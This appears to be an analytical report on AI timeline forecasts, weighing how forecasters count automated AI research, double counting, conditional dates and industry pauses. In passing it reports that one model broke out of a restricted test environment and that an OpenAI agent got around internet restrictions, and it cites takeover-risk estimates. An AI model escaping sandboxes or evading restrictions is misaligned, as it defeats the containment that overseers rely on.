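| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
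| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In December, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as laboratories ran out of compute to shift into reinforcement learning. They had not slowed by April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added three new models to the data and switched to METR's revised time horizons. Kokotajlo then shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

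Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half shift in his forecast. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion. The April change therefore came mainly from better models and growing use, and involved no new measurement of how much AI speeds up research.

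By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or how superexponential the trend is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive: coding uplift and AI companies' revenue.

The simple uplift method assumes that the gain above 1x doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders 2x as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

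The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, their answers mean the gain above 1x doubled every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend, lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months, which would bring the forecast for the automated coder forward to November 2027. The trend could still be accurate if staff exaggerated to the same degree throughout, but not if they exaggerated more because they were enthusiastic about the newest model.

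Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates in the full model. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the authors acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased. The August version also accounted for the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

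### The November update

METR published its findings on Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

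The authors name METR's report as their biggest reason. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) likewise calls it the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm among AI safety researchers. METR's estimates imply that AI has made overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In April, the acceleration was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The change probably reflects better access to Anthropic's data as well as faster research.

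Lifland and colleagues dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
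| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't include any further speed-up from automation, yet they give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecast therefore depends less than it used to on how the feedback works. It depends more on whether the past year's pace at Anthropic is real and will last, and on whether the straight-line trends lead to the milestone.

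The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the AI Futures Model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4%. The date comes from keeping only the simulations that fit METR's estimate, so it describes an extreme few per cent of runs from a model that had just made a large error. The analysis considers several explanations for the error but reaches no strong conclusion. When the simulations also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

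The size of the update also depends on METR's central estimate and on the comparison period, which thezvi gives as March 2024 to October 2025. At the low end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI causes 80% of that acceleration, AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.24x, which would have been much less surprising under the model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation, that compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the cause, but more experiments could still have contributed. If Tadepalli is right, Lifland and colleagues have kept simulations in which AI causes a speed-up that actually came from extra chips. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's argument that more staff, new data or a research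 breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

The forecast becomes more speculative beyond AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches or beats the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, while sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman researchers to AI that is good at everything. Other kinds of work may need data that AI researchers can't quickly collect.

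The AI Futures Model has only a weak answer to that objection. In December 2025 it described its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, and a finding about Anthropic's research speed doesn't improve that translation. Its 2027 date for automated research is therefore much better supported than its odds for AI that can do every expert's job.

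## Should a timeline forecast count automated AI research?

Forecasters who agree about chips, power and algorithms can still give dates years apart because they treat automated research differently. The AI Futures Project includes it in its forecast dates. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, bases his main argument on METR's time-horizon trend and treats automated research as a reason progress might come sooner. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody knows what happens when a laboratory has far more research talent than computing power. Naam thinks forecasters should stop theorising and go by what AI does in real workplaces.

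### Leaving it out is also an assumption

Forecasters who leave out automated research still make an assumption about it. Those who extend a past trend assume that AI will keep helping research at its past average, and those who use a model like Cotra's assume that better AI won't speed research up. Both assumptions are hard to defend now that METR attributes most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI.

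How much AI speeds up AI research is still very uncertain. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is "hard to say exactly how much". A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones thinks METR's public report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

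Uncertainty about how much AI speeds up AI research is a poor reason to leave the effect out of a forecast. Even at the low end of METR's estimates, AI makes Anthropic's progress roughly a quarter faster, so a forecaster who assumes no effect is choosing a value below that range.

Forecasts should also count automated research because, unlike a late data centre, it can change the growth rate. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more advances in mathematics in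 October 2026 than the previous decade had. He concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but points out that it also gets far more attention and investment.

Mathematics is a reasonable precedent for how suddenly automation can arrive. It is a much weaker guide to how large the effect on AI research would be, because checking a new training method requires a training run, which takes far more computing power than checking a proof.

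### Counting the same help twice

Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Then the doubling time without AI would be 6.8 months. A forecaster who speeds up the four-month trend by 1.7x gets a doubling time of 2.4 months, which counts AI's help twice. The forecast for five doublings would then be 12 months instead of 20.

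A forecast should adjust only for the change in how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up rises from 1.7x to 2.5x, the trend should quicken by 2.5/1.7, or about 1.5x, and the doubling time should fall from four months to 2.7. Dividing four months by the full 2.5 would give 1.6 months, which is too short because the four-month doubling time already reflects the 1.7x speed-up.

In practice the overlap is only partial, because most trends mix older and newer data. METR compares the year from October 2025 with the 19 months before it. If progress ran at 1x in the first period and 1.9x in the second, the average over all 31 months is about 1.35x. A forecaster who extends that average includes roughly 40% of the acceleration, probably without knowing it.

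The AI Futures Project made a mistake of this kind in its model. It assumed that humans would reach today's pace of progress without AI, so it underestimated how fast effective compute was growing and overestimated how much each increase in it improved capability. It then applied that overestimate to a future in which AI speeds up research, which made the forecast dates too early. Lifland and colleagues corrected this in August 2026, explaining that the old approximation had become less accurate as AI's contribution grew.

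Another overlap is harder to correct. If ideas get harder to find, research effort has to keep growing just to hold the trend steady, and in recent years some of that growth has come from AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has long had feedback loops of this sort. A straight trend may therefore already depend on AI's help increasing at its old rate, so a forecast should count only a faster increase as extra. METR's findings suggest that the increase has been faster since late 2025, but they cover only one year at one company.

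### When one guess decides the date

The strongest practical objection to counting automated AI research is that this one term can move a forecast by years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the superhuman coder by five years, and weaker feedback from automated research accounted for up to three of them. Eleven months later, Lifland brought forward his median for the superhuman AI researcher by about three years, mainly because of one report about one company.

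Forecasters' own judgements about automated AI research are also unstable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After more careful thought, the commenter soon corrected part of the answer, moved towards slightly longer timelines, and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Naam would say that this comes from extrapolating without data from real work. His own data come from OpenAI and Google. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because he thinks the company hasn't published anything detailed enough, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. His data and METR's report therefore don't directly contradict each other, especially as AI can save people time on projects it couldn't finish alone.

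Leaving automated AI research out of a forecast makes it steadier, but the date remains just as uncertain, so giving a wide range is more honest. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, used the AI Futures Model and got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He also gave a 25% chance that a step missing from the model would make the later stages take at least six months, even if the equations predicted less.

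### How far ahead does the choice matter?

The next table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling that takes four months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last (because AI helps more and more), the same time, or 10% longer (because compute growth slows). After five doublings, the horizon is about three working months, and after ten it is about eight working years.

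| Each doubling compared with the last | One working month (3.4 doublings) | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 12 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| The same | 14 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 15 months | 24 months | 64 months |

The fastest and slowest paths reach a one-month horizon about three months apart. That gap is shorter than one doubling, and METR's measurement error is usually about a factor of two, or one doubling. A forecaster can therefore ignore the feedback from automated research at this horizon and lose very little accuracy. The gap grows to eight months at five doublings and more than three years at ten. Counting from the end of 2026, the fastest path reaches ten doublings in early 2029 and the slowest in spring 2032.

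New measurements won't quickly distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. After 16 months, the time horizon has doubled five times on the accelerating path and 4.1 times on the steady one, a difference of a factor of 1.9. Until then, METR's usual measurement error could hide the difference.

Both effects may also happen together. If AI makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last and slower compute growth makes it 10% longer, the two nearly cancel (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99) and ten doublings take 38 months. Ignoring both effects gives 40 months, which is almost right. Correcting only for compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did, gives 64 months, and correcting only for automation gives 26. The equal 10% figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the real effects balance, but it is risky to include only one of them.

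### What forecasters have predicted

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predicted dates from anyone who wants to take part. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his odds of an AI that builds its own successor, according to The Decoder. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper with tentative extrapolations, which Exame reported.

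Christiano gave his odds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of those odds, which applies only if nobody slows down.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Role of automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot survey | August 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Closely tied to the question |
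| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Up to each person |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | It is the milestone |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | A reason for earlier dates |
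| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Up to each person |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others | September 2026 | AI automates months-long research projects | Possible by mid-2028 | It is the milestone |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year | The main driver |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | It is the milestone |

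Forecasters who put automated AI research at the centre give dates around 2027 and 2028, while those who leave its role open give dates from the 2030s to 2050. Automation can't account for the whole gap, because the forecasts use very different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a system could meet Clark's milestone and still be useless at most of those jobs.

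Most of these judgements also came before METR's November report, so they are probably out of date. Christiano's forecast shows how much one person's view can change. In 2023, Patel gave Christiano's timelines in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now puts more than double that 15% on a single year, though the two milestones may not be exactly the same.

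Christiano also puts the chance of an AI takeover at a "coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is an estimate of risk, not of when AI will reach some capability. He says no quantitative model or comparable set of past events can supply a number for takeover, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

A survey could measure how much each person's forecast depends on automated AI research by asking for two dates, one assuming that AI's help to researchers stays at today's level and one without that assumption, and comparing them. None of the published results above seems to allow that comparison.

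### Did forecasts that counted automation do better?

*AI 2027* is the best-known test, and its co-authors have graded it several times. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their estimate early in the year was about 65%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the August version dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute.

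The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Its predictions about hacking were more accurate. FutureSearch, which helped write the accompanying timelines forecast, points out that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and broke out of a restricted test environment. The model's developers had seen these abilities emerge from general progress in coding and reasoning, as the scenario described. However, both groups were assessing their own work, and correct predictions about hacking don't show whether AI speeds up research.

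These forecasts all counted automated research but misjudged how much it would speed up progress. *AI 2027* first overestimated the speed-up and then, within months, underestimated it. In April the speed-up was far below the scenario's, and by November METR's figures put it five months ahead. Forecasters who counted automation but expected less of it did worse. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15–1.3x in 2026, and the August version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of what METR then found.

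Extending past trends has predicted progress well so far. Epoch AI's figure of 15 ECI points a year comes from data up to December 2025. Extended from GPT-5's score of 150, it predicts just under 170 for late November 2026. The best public model scored 173, so the trend was about three months behind. The gap of a little over three points is about the size of the scores' margin of error. A forecast of public benchmark scores would have been almost as accurate without any further speed-up. For Anthropic's unreleased models, leaving it out would have caused a larger error.

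Several people who predicted slower progress than the trend were less accurate than the trend itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Kokotajlo expected something similar in December 2025. No slowdown was visible by November 2026, though one could still come in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

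Neither of these errors had much to do with automated research. Much of the faster progress since 2024 came with reasoning models, before AI was helping researchers much. A forecaster who predicted rapid benchmark gains because of automation could have been right about the gains but wrong about their cause. The milestones that would distinguish the two approaches, such as an automated coder, haven't been reached yet.

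### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional, because their dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't been clear about this. Their supplementary material implied that they had adjusted for deliberate slowdowns, while some of them had explicitly been assuming the opposite. In November, they attached a similar condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", to their 2027 date.

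To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a reader has to add the chance that the condition fails. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed and a 20% chance if companies or governments slow development. If a slowdown is as likely as not, the overall chance is

$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

so a milestone that looks more likely than not becomes less likely than not, with no change in anyone's view of the technology.

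The condition has already partly failed. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after one of its agents got around internet restrictions.

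These pauses are short compared with the differences between forecasts. At four months per doubling, a two-week pause sets progress back by at most an eighth of a doubling, and by less if researchers keep working on other things. OpenAI's pauses didn't stop it from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

A longer slowdown is possible but far from agreed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Amodei has since published a second essay with a five-part proposal for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI has released figures on the perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of its base models over time and suggested that the industry could use them to pace development. If other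 laboratories published the same data along with their training compute, forecasters could estimate algorithmic progress much better.

A forecast can also affect whether the condition it assumes holds. The AI Futures Project followed its November dates with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If that happened, its 2027 forecast could not be properly tested. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting nearer-term results, such as the speed-up METR would measure at Anthropic in six months, and by giving a second date in case AI development slows down.

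The effect of a slowdown also depends on its type. A pause in all development would push every later date back by roughly the length of the pause. Rules that stopped laboratories from using more AI in research would instead weaken the feedback. That would move a forecast from the top row of the earlier table towards the middle one, where ten doublings take 40 months instead of 26. Forecasters who leave out automated research can't estimate the effect of such rules.

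### Publishing the date both ways

The most useful compromise is to separate AI's present contribution to AI research from any future increase. Every forecast should include the present contribution, because METR has measured something like it and recent trends already reflect part of it. Any further increase is much more speculative, so forecasters should publish one date that assumes this increase and one that does not.

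Starting from 16 hours at the end of 2026, AI's time horizon would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in April 2029 if it kept doubling every four months. If AI's growing help with research made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the date would be September 2028. If slower compute growth made each doubling 10% longer than the last, it would be February 2030. All three dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

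The forecaster should also state the speed-up behind each date, whether it applies to a programmer's output or a company's overall progress, and the baseline it is measured against. The baseline matters because, according to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

Some forecasters already treat automated research separately, at least in part. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names it as a risk to the baseline forecast but doesn't calculate a second date that includes it. The AI Futures Project lets readers change its model's settings on a website, and its November update presented methods that assume no further speed-up alongside methods that include one.
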